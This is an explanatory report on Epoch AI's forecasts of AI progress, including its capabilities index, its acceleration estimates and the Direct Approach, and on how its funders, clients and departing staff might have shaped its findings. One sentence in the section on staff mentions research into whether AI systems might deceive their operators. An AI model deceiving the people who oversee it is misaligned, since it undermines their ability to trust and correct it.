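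The uncertainty about software progress matters less for a forecast in which the compute and software trends both continue. In the 2025 paper's units, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year. With the k from Llama 2, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.20 × ln 5 = 0.32 a year and software adds 0.26, for a total of 0.58. With the k from Llama 3.1, compute adds 0.19 and software 0.40, for a total of 0.59. The estimates of software progress from the two model families differ fivefold, but the totals are nearly identical because the method attributes to software whatever gains it does not attribute to compute.

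The estimates based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also differ on how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing. The slowdown would be 55% with Llama 2 but only a third with Llama 3.1. Epoch has not managed to measure this effect well, so it is uncertain how much the constraints it found on chips, power and money would slow AI down.

### The Direct Approach

To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much effective compute it would take. In 2023 Epoch's Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed estimating this with a method called the Direct Approach. Suppose a model writes scientific papers and an expert must judge whether a scientist or a machine wrote them. The better the model, the more text the expert must read to be sure. If the expert still can't tell after a whole paper, the model can probably do the scientist's work. Scaling laws predict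 how a model's error falls as compute rises, so they also predict how much compute a model would need before the expert had to read more than a given amount of text.

Barnett and Besiroglu's method needs two numbers that nobody had measured, and Epoch AI took both from polls of its own staff. The first is the reading length that would count as success. The staff's 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, while a typical scientific paper has about 5,600. The second is how many times slower people are than an ideal judge who uses every statistical clue in the text. The median guess was 53, with plausible values from 10 to 290. At the middle of both ranges, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens (21,000 ÷ 53). Epoch called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

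The method gives something close to an upper limit on the compute required, because a company might achieve good reasoning with less compute than it takes to imitate human text almost perfectly. Epoch therefore moved every estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of the time, by multiplying the difference between the exponents by five sevenths. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

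An interactive model then projected how much effective compute a company could afford. In the model, spending on a training run started at $61 million in 2023 and grew by 146% to 246% a year until it reached a ceiling, set at a small share of the world economy. The model also included falling chip prices and software progress of about 2.5-fold a year, a rate Epoch borrowed from image recognition. In each of many simulations, transformative AI arrived in the year when the available effective compute exceeded the requirement.

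Epoch's model gave a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. The best-known earlier forecast of this type had a median of 2050. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, Epoch's largest funder.

Much of the speed comes from the assumption about spending, which Epoch changed in October 2023. Until then, Epoch assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, based on the largest training runs. It then decided that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide. Both rates were defensible readings of the past. But by 2029, the model's median year, $61 million grows to about $1.1 billion at the middle of the old range and about $41 billion at the middle of the new one, a 36-fold difference.

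Epoch wrote that the results "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views" and presented them as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict. Epoch itself still concluded that current trends, if they continued, would probably lead within several decades to AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth. That claim is much weaker than the 2029 result and depends less on the polls.

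### GATE

Epoch's 2025 model, GATE, also simulates AI's effect on the economy. The Direct Approach takes the growth of spending and software from past trends, so it cannot allow for AI that pays for its own expansion. In GATE, AI gradually takes over more of the tasks that people do, including research on chips and software. This makes the economy richer and speeds up the research, and both allow more compute, which automates further tasks. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the AI Futures Project, GATE gives a date of 2034 for AGI when every setting is at its median.

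According to GATE, the best plan would be to spend $25 trillion on AI at once, about a fifth of everything the world produced in 2023. The reasoning is that if AI can do most human work, and human work earns tens of trillions of dollars a year, then almost any sum that brings automation forward by a few years is worth spending. Epoch later questioned this result in its essay on lead times, arguing that real investors can't be sure of the return and put their money in step by step.

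The figure reflects the size of the payoff in the model more than what companies will do. It is also a good reason to be careful with GATE's date, because a model that lets investment rise suddenly can reach any compute requirement early.

Epoch's measurements can move such forecasts considerably, as an older model with a similar structure shows. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, for which Epoch built an interactive version, predicted AGI in 2040 when he first published it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and that with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

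### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Scores on most benchmarks go from near zero to near perfect within a year or two, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes such comparisons possible by linking many benchmarks together. Even if an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, models released between them share benchmarks with both.

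The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60 in the original paper) should score 23% and GPT-5 (2.65) should score 87%. In practice, a computer starts from the scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

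Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit did not use release dates, yet estimated capability at the frontier rose in a fairly straight line over time. The ECI paper's capability scores also matched METR's time horizons well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon in a linear fit.

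The published index uses more convenient units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

In these units, GPT-5 looks less disappointing than it did to many people. It scored only about 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, but 24 points above GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored 7 points above GPT-3.5. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 felt like a small advance because companies had begun releasing models more often, and most of the improvement since GPT-4 had already reached users in smaller steps.

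Models from different companies have different strengths, which a single number does not show. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also warned that their set of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

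### The acceleration of 2024

In a Data Insight with scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. Epoch fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to the scores of the 17 models that had held the top position since December 2021, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the top score rising by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

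The ratio of those slopes is 1.85, rounded up to a "90% acceleration" in the headline. Its 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the speed-up could be modest or very large. When Epoch resampled the frontier models 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty for extra complexity. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smoothly steepening curve, and data that follow such a curve can easily appear to have a bend.

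Epoch's paper on the index had found a similar bend, with a ratio of 1.95, but treated it more cautiously. The researchers had tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They counted an acceleration only if the speed at least doubled, so the 1.95 ratio fell just short. They recommended using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

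The estimated date of the speed-up is slightly too early for the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, but Epoch's 90% interval for when the trend steepened ends on 19 August. A likely reason is that Epoch's two trend lines had to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, the connected lines would have to steepen before the jump to match the results after it.

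### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, addressed several of these weaknesses. It used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, a model writes machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

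Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Others had a bend or steepened steadily, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another had separate lines for reasoning models and all other models that could have a gap between them.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later models, because a flexible curve can always closely match the data it was fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of the series, measured the curve's error on models released over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

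On three of the measures, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, clearly better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The 1.85 figure above instead compares the whole frontier before the bend with the whole frontier after it. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a new line for a kind of model that did not yet exist.

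Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say how fast progress would be from then on. Data since then fit a steady, faster pace better than an accelerating one. In November 2026, Epoch's dashboard showed a rise of 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models arrived, about the same as the earlier estimate of 15.5. METR found that Anthropic has sped up sharply since October 2025, but the industry's frontier has not yet visibly accelerated again.

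WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch suggested that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at restricted conditions like WeirdML's. It added that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect an acceleration reliably.

Epoch AI also warned that the three measures on which progress sped up focus on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on those subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much, or at all, so the finding doesn't show that AI is getting better at legal or management work twice as fast as before.

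### Whether the measures share a flaw

Three measures that accelerate at about the same time may not be independent evidence of faster progress, because the same error could affect all of them. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, just as companies began training models for those tasks. If the tests in an index shift towards what the newest models do best, the index will rise faster even when general ability does not.

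The slopes could have a similar effect. The ECI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. If that is wrong, a step at one end of the scale may not equal a step at the other, and the index can still rank the models but cannot reliably show whether progress sped up.

The apparent acceleration in METR's time horizons may also come from combining different tests, because METR's set of tasks joins very short ones to much longer ones. If one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and its successor 98%, the difference is hardly visible on a single step, but on a task of 20 steps the older model succeeds 36% of the time and the newer one 67%. Steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden speed-up as models move from short tasks to long ones. The mathematics index also has only one benchmark from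 before 2024. WeirdML, a single test, shows no acceleration, as one would expect if combining tests caused the acceleration elsewhere.

But WeirdML fits Epoch's explanation equally well, and nobody has shown that the flaw is large enough to account for a near doubling. AI companies' revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmark design, has also grown faster since 2024, though prices and marketing affect it too. Running a few old and new models on one fixed, varied set of questions would be a better test than adding another index made from the same kinds of benchmark. For now, the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 is safer for mathematics and programming than for general ability.

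### How forecasters used the numbers

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has an obvious use for evidence of fast progress, but its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* used Epoch's figures mainly as a cross-check on its own forecast. It extrapolated Epoch's data on AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and found that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It cautioned that every earlier technology boom has levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue would amount to AGI. In the same survey of methods, it quoted GATE's date of 2034 and noted that this came from median settings, but it left out Epoch's reservations about the investment result.

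The project's own model extends METR's time horizons, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and for AI that speeds up AI research. The forecasters acknowledge that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In most of their simulations, software contributes more than compute to progress towards AGI, even though Epoch's range for software is 1 to 50.

The model behind *AI 2027* originally gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for an AI that could replace a company's best programmers. The December 2025 version gave 2032 with its median settings. Most of the change came from a more careful treatment of how much AI helps researchers before it can replace them, and less from new evidence. The original early date therefore depended mostly on assumptions about AI research, which Erdil and Trammell dispute, rather than on Epoch's measurements of compute and software.

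Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his personal median later still, from the late 2030 that his settings produced to mid-2032. He did so partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and partly because it left out a possible shortage of training data, which Epoch had studied since 2022. His 90th percentile was 2085. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly went with the model over his own intuition that fully automated coding was no more than five years away.

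Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, relied on Epoch more heavily. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) called the ECI the indicator of frontier progress he cared about most. He said that AI had advanced two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived, but added that other ways of reading the data show a smaller acceleration. He therefore kept Epoch's doubt about the size of the speed-up, but he introduced the index as a blend of results from many subjects, a description that barely reflects Epoch's warning about mathematics and programming.

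Wiblin did make that point about METR's graph, and it shaped his conclusions. He considered the gap between clean and messy tasks perhaps the biggest remaining uncertainty about AI, and spent part of the episode on an AI-managed café in Stockholm. The AI arranged an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

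## Whether funders, clients and staff shaped the findings

Coefficient Giving helped pay for both Epoch's 2029 forecast of transformative AI and the studies that gave reasons to expect slower progress. AI companies and investment firms have also paid Epoch for work, and some of its researchers left to start a company that automates jobs. Any of these ties could have affected what Epoch studied or concluded, though not all in the same direction.

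### The grants from Coefficient Giving

The dates and amounts below come from Epoch AI, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The foundation stated the purposes of the first four grants, and the other purposes are Epoch's labels.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support: trends in machine learning and forecasts of transformative AI |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
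| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support: the pace of AI progress |
| April 2024 (disputed) | $4,132,488 | General support: the pace of progress, forecasts of advanced AI and its economic effects |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | A public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
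| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

Nearly half of the total came in October 2026, after Epoch had published most of its main findings on the speed of AI progress. Until then the foundation had given about $25 million.

Open Philanthropy's published reasons for funding Epoch are short. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch's work on trends and forecasts in one sentence and places the grant in the foundation's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The foundation doesn't ask for a particular conclusion in any of its published reasons, but a funder that wanted one would be very unlikely to say so in a public notice.

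Sources disagree about the date of the $4.1 million grant. Epoch's list gives April 2024, as did an older version, *Our Funding*. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the award to February 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, and it pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, also includes 2025 in the grant's title.

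Epoch's fundraising totals fit the earlier date better. Epoch AI reported raising $10.3 million in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, which implies about $7.4 million for 2024. The other donations it lists for 2025 come to almost $10 million, so adding this grant would bring that year to $14 million. Without the grant, nearly all of the $7.4 million for 2024 would have to have come from clients and small donors. This check is rough, because dating the grant to 2024 leaves only about $350,000 in 2025 for thirteen commissioned projects, which seems too little. Epoch may count some grants in a different year from the one it lists. The foundation may also have agreed to the grant in 2024 and recorded it later.

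### Other donors, clients and investments

The other donations with stated amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the donations on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000, and Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting very fast progress, gave $200,000 towards a new benchmark.

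Epoch also does paid work. Its main clients in AI and finance are these.

| Client | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25); an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program for checking answers to open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | *AI in 2030*; the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index; tests of Gemini Deep Think (2025) and of its AI co-mathematician (2026) |
| xAI | A test of Grok 4's mathematics (2025) |
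| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Sequoia Capital | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |
| Bridgewater Associates | Consultations (2025–26) |

Governments and an electricity research institute have been clients too. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients a retainer, with staff answering questions within 24 hours. Epoch does not list what its clients paid, so outsiders can't compare the clients' importance with the foundation's.

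The list is relevant to two results on FrontierMath. DeepMind paid for the test in which its AI co-mathematician set a record on Tier 4, and OpenAI paid for an audit in the same year that Epoch corrected the benchmark and scores went up. Both companies had an interest in high scores. That does not make the results wrong, but few outsiders can check the corrections because most of the problems are private.

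Epoch also puts part of its money into semiconductor and AI shares. It explains that if AI grows very fast, the shares should rise, giving it more to spend just when the public most needs good information about AI. But the investment gives Epoch a small financial interest in people believing that AI will grow fast. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* forbids the newsletter's staff to own shares in companies they cover, or AI-related funds. That rule applies to personal savings, while Epoch's holdings belong to the organisation, but the temptation is similar. Epoch does not say how much it holds.

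Epoch's main protection is its independence policy. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, promises to disclose who sponsors its research, and, before taking on a partner, asks whether Epoch will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". In June 2025, Sevilla published five questions that Epoch asks about possible partners, and none was about editorial independence. Epoch's current list has six questions, including one on editorial independence. The policy does not cover the private reports that some clients receive, and outsiders cannot check whether Epoch follows it.

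### The choice of people and questions

Epoch's staff have not stayed mostly alarmed about AI, which suggests that the foundation didn't pick Epoch for its alarm. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder, left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might deceive the people who run them. Tamay Besiroglu, another founder, left to automate jobs. Sevilla has written that he started Epoch partly to learn about the risks of AI and became more sceptical of them as he learned more. He now favours faster development on balance, although he worries about AI concentrating power in a few hands.

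The founders shared the belief that AI would be enormously important. Epoch AI's founding announcement offered salaries of $60,000 to $80,000, low for people who could work in machine learning, so the jobs would have appealed most to applicants who already held that belief. A foundation didn't have to select for it. Outsiders also can't see which research groups the foundation turned down, so it is hard to tell how much its choice mattered.

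People connected to the foundation have some influence over how Epoch is run. Epoch became an independent nonprofit in early 2025, and a year later its board had four members: Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra and Davidson had both published well-known forecasts on the subject Epoch studies. Cotra wrote the 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy that had a median of 2050, and Davidson wrote the Full Takeoff Model. A critic would have more reason to worry if Epoch had confirmed Cotra's date, but its Direct Approach gave a date two decades earlier.

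Funders can also influence which questions get answered, for example by tying grants to particular projects. About 92% of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. But general support still pays for more of what Epoch already does, so someone who thinks that forecasts of powerful AI crowd out work on present harms would object to it as much as to a grant for one forecast.

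Epoch's plans for 2026 illustrate this. In January 2026 it described three investigations it was ready to start once funded, each of which would have taken three months. One would have examined whether a shortage of training data was likely to hold back scaling, and could easily have produced another tempering finding. Another would have asked whether the cost of running AI models would keep falling. Two months later Coefficient Giving paid $2.74 million for the data-centre tracker. The foundation could have preferred the tracker without having anything against the data study, and it may never have received a proposal for the study. But a count of published results will miss this kind of influence because it leaves out studies that were never funded.

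### Grants after tempering findings

The next table sets the larger grants beside some of the main findings that came out before the next one.

| Grant | Tempering findings | Fast-progress findings |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, $2.0 million | Good text runs out in about 2024 (2022) | |
| April 2023, $6.9 million | | Direct Approach, median 2029 (2023); rapid software progress (2024) |
| April 2024, $4.1 million | Text runs out in about 2028; limits on moving data between chips (both 2024) | Scaling can continue until 2030 (2024) |
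| April 2025, $8.5 million | Erdil's 20-year median; longer lead times (both 2025) | *AI in 2030*; acceleration since 2024 (both 2025) |
| October 2026, $22.7 million | too recent | too recent |

The 2024 scaling report is in the last column because it supports fast progress against the view that scaling was about to stop.

The foundation did not drop Epoch for publishing findings that tempered claims of rapid AI progress. It gave more than three times as much in April 2023 as it had before the first data paper, and its largest grant came after the essays on long timelines and lead times. If the disputed grant dates from February 2025, it also followed such findings, in the 2024 papers on data and chips.

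This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks. Before each of the last two grants in the table, Epoch had published both findings that AI progress was fast and findings that tempered such claims, so a foundation that liked only the first kind still had a reason to renew. It might also have valued Epoch's databases, which are useful whatever the forecasts say, or its reputation among people who distrust the AI safety movement. A policy researcher in Washington told Epoch in a 2025 survey that it was "highly trusted by all camps". Both a neutral funder and one trying to spread alarm would want some grantees with that reputation.

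Funders may not have minded the tempering findings. Erdil's median date for automating all remote work was about 2045, earlier than Cotra's 2050. The two forecasts define the goal differently, but a funder that had worked with the 2050 date for years had little reason to feel threatened by Erdil's.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a renewal can prove. Suppose a neutral funder would renew Epoch's grant with a probability of 90%, and one that wanted alarm would do so with a probability of 60%, for the reasons above. A reader who starts out thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance that the funder is neutral at

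0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Three renewals would raise this figure to 77% if they were independent. They aren't, because whatever made an alarmist funder keep Epoch once would probably make it do so again.

A refusal to renew a grant right after an unwelcome result would be much stronger evidence that findings affected funding, since a neutral funder would seldom do that. But readers mostly hear from research groups that kept their funding. It would be better to compare Epoch with other groups that the same foundation supported, including those it dropped, and check whether their findings affected which ones lost funding.

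### Pressure on conclusions

If a funder or client had pressured Epoch's researchers, there might be signs of it, such as results that favour whoever paid for them or complaints from former staff. The complaints described below are about Epoch's secrecy and what its staff did next, and the critics do not accuse Epoch of changing a result. Former employees who reject much of the case for AI risk would have had little reason to protect a foundation that accepts it. Still, people can avoid a subject without being asked to, particularly when one donor pays for most of their work.

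Epoch spent $5 million in 2025. At that rate, the April 2025 grant alone would have covered 20 months, and the October 2026 grant would cover four and a half years. Losing a donor of that size would be very hard, but an organisation with several years of money in the bank can risk annoying one for a while.

Two pairs of publications allow a rough test of whether clients got friendlier results. In September 2025 Epoch published *AI in 2030*, which DeepMind had paid for and which treated continued scaling as the most likely outcome. That month it also published the essay arguing that longer lead times would slow compute growth, which does not appear among its commissioned work. The commissioned report was the more optimistic of the two. But DeepMind also commissioned the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the researchers declined to count a 1.95-fold speed-up as an acceleration,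 while Epoch's own Data Insight put "90% acceleration" in its headline. The two pairs suggest opposite answers, and two are too few to settle the question.

The clearest known case of a payer limiting what Epoch could say involves OpenAI.

### The FrontierMath contract

When Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for its support.

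A month later, one of the contractors who had worked on the problems complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid discussing problems by email or writing them up in online editors. Many of them did not know that an AI company would receive the problems and solutions. The contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known.

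Epoch AI published its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI would receive only the questions for a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch would use to check OpenAI's claims independently.

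The holdout set was not ready, although Besiroglu, replying to the post for Epoch, wrote as though it already existed. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, said on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it and could not yet vouch for OpenAI's score, though he personally believed the score was honest. The public therefore had only OpenAI's own report of the result that made FrontierMath famous.

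Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Its agreement did allow it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an unnamed AI company, so confidentiality explains why they did not hear OpenAI's name but not why many were told nothing. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some contributors and not others. Sevilla later wrote that it had told only those who asked.

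Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on the problems. Several readers wanted the agreement in writing. Others pointed out that it would not stop a company from trying a hundred changes to a small model, testing each version on the problems, and keeping the changes that raise the score. The company would end up with a model fitted to the test without ever training on an answer, and rivals without the problems couldn't do the same. Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is fairly believable, because Epoch's contributors had begun writing problems only around September.

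The critics were harder on OpenAI than on Epoch. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about human-level AI, who said OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to that goal than it was. The economist Romer wrote of the "collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. That was premature, since AI companies kept reporting their scores on the benchmark for another year and a half, but his objection to a secret sponsor with privileged access was fair.

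Nobody has published what OpenAI paid Epoch for the problems. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate a total of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, plus a project lead's salary and fees for full-time writers. With 300 problems and the same assumptions, the range falls to about $190,000 to $1.1 million. On either estimate, OpenAI paid much less than Coefficient Giving did, but it had a say in when Epoch could name it as the sponsor, which the foundation is not known to have had.

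The foundation's reputation may have helped OpenAI too. The post's author thought that many mathematicians would accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by Open Philanthropy than from OpenAI. If so, some of them worked for less than they would have charged OpenAI, without knowing they were working for it.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. It promised that before anyone started work on a later benchmark, it would name the sponsor and explain who could see the data. In June 2025 it also committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. This commitment did not cover Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which Epoch delivered that summer, because OpenAI had already commissioned it. OpenAI could see 30 of the 50 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Under its *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*,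 Epoch keeps ownership of what it produces for consulting clients.

The affair is a good reason not to rely on Epoch's word alone about its independence, at least before 2025. But it is a poor example of a sponsor paying for a favorable result, because Epoch published its own test of o3, in which o3 scored well below the figure OpenAI had announced.

### The departure for Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise doing people's jobs. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Barnett had already left Epoch and the other two planned to stay for about another month. Sevilla later counted four people who had left.

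The anger came mostly from people who worry about AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Another critic saw the move as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been directly helping to develop more powerful models. In online discussions among effective altruists, some objected that money given for AI safety had been used to train and support people who were now speeding AI up. One asked whether an organisation whose views change after it raises money should offer to return what it has not spent. In early 2023, Epoch had been raising money to cover costs until September 2025, so it could still have been spending donations from people who expected something else.

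Others thought the critics had misread Epoch from the start. Epoch had publicly promised to study where AI was going, and the people who left had been openly sceptical of the standard arguments about AI risk for some time. In their view, donors who assumed that a group working on AI forecasts must share their fears had not looked very closely. This seems mostly right from Epoch's public statements, though any private assurances it gave donors could change that assessment.

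Sevilla answered that his own views were not Epoch's and that people could use Epoch's work whatever they believed, as *AI 2027* had done. In June he wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator and that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to leave for different projects. If they wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, he wrote, Epoch might negotiate a deal at a fair price. He did not say whether Mechanize had made such a deal.

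The founders defended the project by saying they expect automation to bring explosive growth and goods that people can't yet imagine. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise in the jobs AI can't do, and that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare payments. That offers little reassurance to people with no property in countries with little welfare, but it is a sincere disagreement about AI. It does not suggest that the founders secretly shared their critics' fears and set them aside for money.

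The episode fits poorly with the theory, held by critics of "doom funding", that a worried foundation pays people to spread worry. The foundation's money had supported people who wanted full automation as soon as possible, and Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch eighteen months after these people announced their plans. The foundation evidently did not require its grantees to be afraid of AI. The departures fit the milder criticism much better, since Besiroglu and his colleagues assumed that AI would transform the economy and disagreed with their critics about whether to welcome it.

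### Which way industry ties push

An AI company that is raising money wants investors to believe in fast progress. The same company may want legislators to believe that powerful AI is decades away, because that would weaken the case for strict rules. To predict which way a report paid for by an AI company would lean, a reader would therefore also need to know whom the company hoped to persuade.

Benchmarks combine both interests. A developer that pays for a new test gains most if existing models fail it and its own next model does much better. This happened with FrontierMath, which OpenAI sponsored. In November 2024 people cited it as evidence that AI could hardly do research mathematics, and within six weeks, in December, they cited it as evidence of astonishing progress. OpenAI had reason to be pleased with both findings.

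Mechanize gave Erdil a business reason to favor slower forecasts. His essay on long timelines, which expressed doubts about runaway AI research, came out around the time the company launched. Barnett described the start-up as a bet that AI's main value would come from broad automation of ordinary work. If AI companies could soon build a machine that taught itself every job, few of them would need to buy training environments from Mechanize. Critics who discount fast forecasts because worried donors funded them should also discount Erdil's forecast because of his interest in Mechanize.

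Erdil probably did not adopt the view for the money. He and his colleagues had argued for it at Epoch before they had a company, and people usually start businesses from what they already believe. The same defence applies to a researcher who worried about AI before taking a grant from Coefficient Giving. Readers still have to judge each argument on its merits, and Nvidia's revenue is a better test of Erdil's forecast than his shareholding is.

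Investment firms have a more direct interest in accuracy, at least in the advice they receive privately. Sequoia and Bridgewater lose money if Epoch tells them what they want to hear and it is wrong. They might still welcome optimistic public forecasts about companies whose shares they own, and Epoch's own portfolio gives it a little of the same interest. Findings that tempered claims of rapid progress, such as those in the essay on lead times, went against that interest.
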